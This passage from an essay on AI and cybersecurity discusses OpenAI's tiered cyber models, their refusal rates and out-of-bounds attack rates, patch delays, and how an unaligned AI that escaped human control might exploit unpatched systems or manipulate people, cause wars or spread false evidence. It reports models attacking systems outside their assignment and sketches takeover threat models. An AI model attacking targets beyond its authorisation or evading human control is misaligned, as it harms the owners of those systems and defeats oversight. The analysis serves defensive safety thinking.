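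OpenAI separates defence from attack mainly by controlling which requests its models refuse. Members of Daybreak Blue, the tier for ordinary defensive work, get general models that refuse most requests to develop attacks. Members of Daybreak Red get models specially trained to handle these requests. In OpenAI's test on such requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2 per cent in the Blue tier, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol, completed 95 per cent in the Red tier.

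The low score in the Blue tier is a poor measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. The model took part in the break-in at Hugging Face when OpenAI had reduced its refusals for a test. This fits Yudkowsky's analogy of an AI that can drive blue cars but refuses to. Refusals protect people only as long as nobody removes them, and someone who stole the model could try to train them away.

Refusals also hinder defenders. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a report that some security researchers feel the limits on the Blue tier put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can download other models and remove the safeguards. If OpenAI loosened the limits, more defenders could test their systems thoroughly, but anyone who tricked OpenAI into admitting them could probe those systems too.

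Developers can also train a model to attack only the systems its user is allowed to test. In a test with a tempting target outside the assignment, GPT-5.6 Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07 per cent. At the lower rate, a million runs would still include about 700 violations. The Vanguard USA also reports that GPT-6 Cyber's training included an imitation of the Hugging Face incident, so a good score on a similar test is weak evidence that the model respects limits in general.

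### After the patch exists

A patch protects only the computers that have it. Anthropic warns of long delays between the discovery of a flaw, the release of a patch and its installation by most users. AI speeds up discovery for both attackers and defenders, but a hospital may still have to delay installing a patch because it can't restart its computers during an operation. Releasing a patch can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. In TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*, Jim Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, says that a patch gives attackers a complete blueprint for an attack. People who are slow to install the patch may then be in more danger than before its release.

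Installing a patch on one computer is a narrow task, and software companies automated much of it long ago. Deciding when a hospital, power station or bank can risk an update that might break something is harder. Whoever decides has to weigh an attack that may never come against the interruption the update will cause, and is usually held responsible for that interruption.

Somebody also has to decide which flaws to repair first. VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks on only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. Putting off most of the others may be sensible against today's criminals, who tend to reuse methods that work. But past attacks are a poor guide to what an unaligned AI that can test thousands of flaws at once would do, and it might choose the ones that people had put off repairing.

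Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets early access to their strongest models. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to help government agencies and essential services with limited resources pay for access. But rival governments may not want an American company's AI to read their code, and the company may not want to give them a model that can also attack. This leaves a serious gap for the five-year task, because an unaligned AI doesn't need to break into the best-defended companies to gain a lasting hold if it can run on poorly defended computers elsewhere.

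### What secure software cannot protect

Even perfect software would leave an unaligned AI other ways to attack. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that an AI that had escaped human control could use methods that responsible defenders would reject. It could manipulate people and institutions with lies, or cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. It also wouldn't need agreement from many people with different beliefs and goals, as its opponents would.

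Narrow AI can help against some of these methods. In one case Anthropic describes, a criminal took over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls to get the bank to transfer $1.5 million. Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop the transfer. Checking one payment is a short task, and the bank can confirm the answer by calling the customer on a known number. Laboratories that make DNA to order could likewise screen each order for dangerous sequences.

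Other defences are harder to divide. If an AI spreads false evidence that one country is about to attack another, software may show that a video is fake, but leaders still have to believe the software and each other. If it causes a pandemic, people need vaccines, factories and hospitals. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* separates defences that people set up before a hostile AI first acts from those they use afterwards. Securing software belongs mostly to the first group. People also need the second group in case the first fails, which means spending money for years on defences they may never use.

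Another participant in the debate over such scenarios expected an escaped AI to face widespread hostility. Once people caught an AI lying or stealing, they would refuse to deal with it, while systems that people trusted could trade openly and call on the police. This would give the defenders a real advantage only if they could recognise the AI behind its false identities and persuade other countries to exclude it too. A government might still protect an AI that offered it a decisive military advantage, and patching software would not prevent this.
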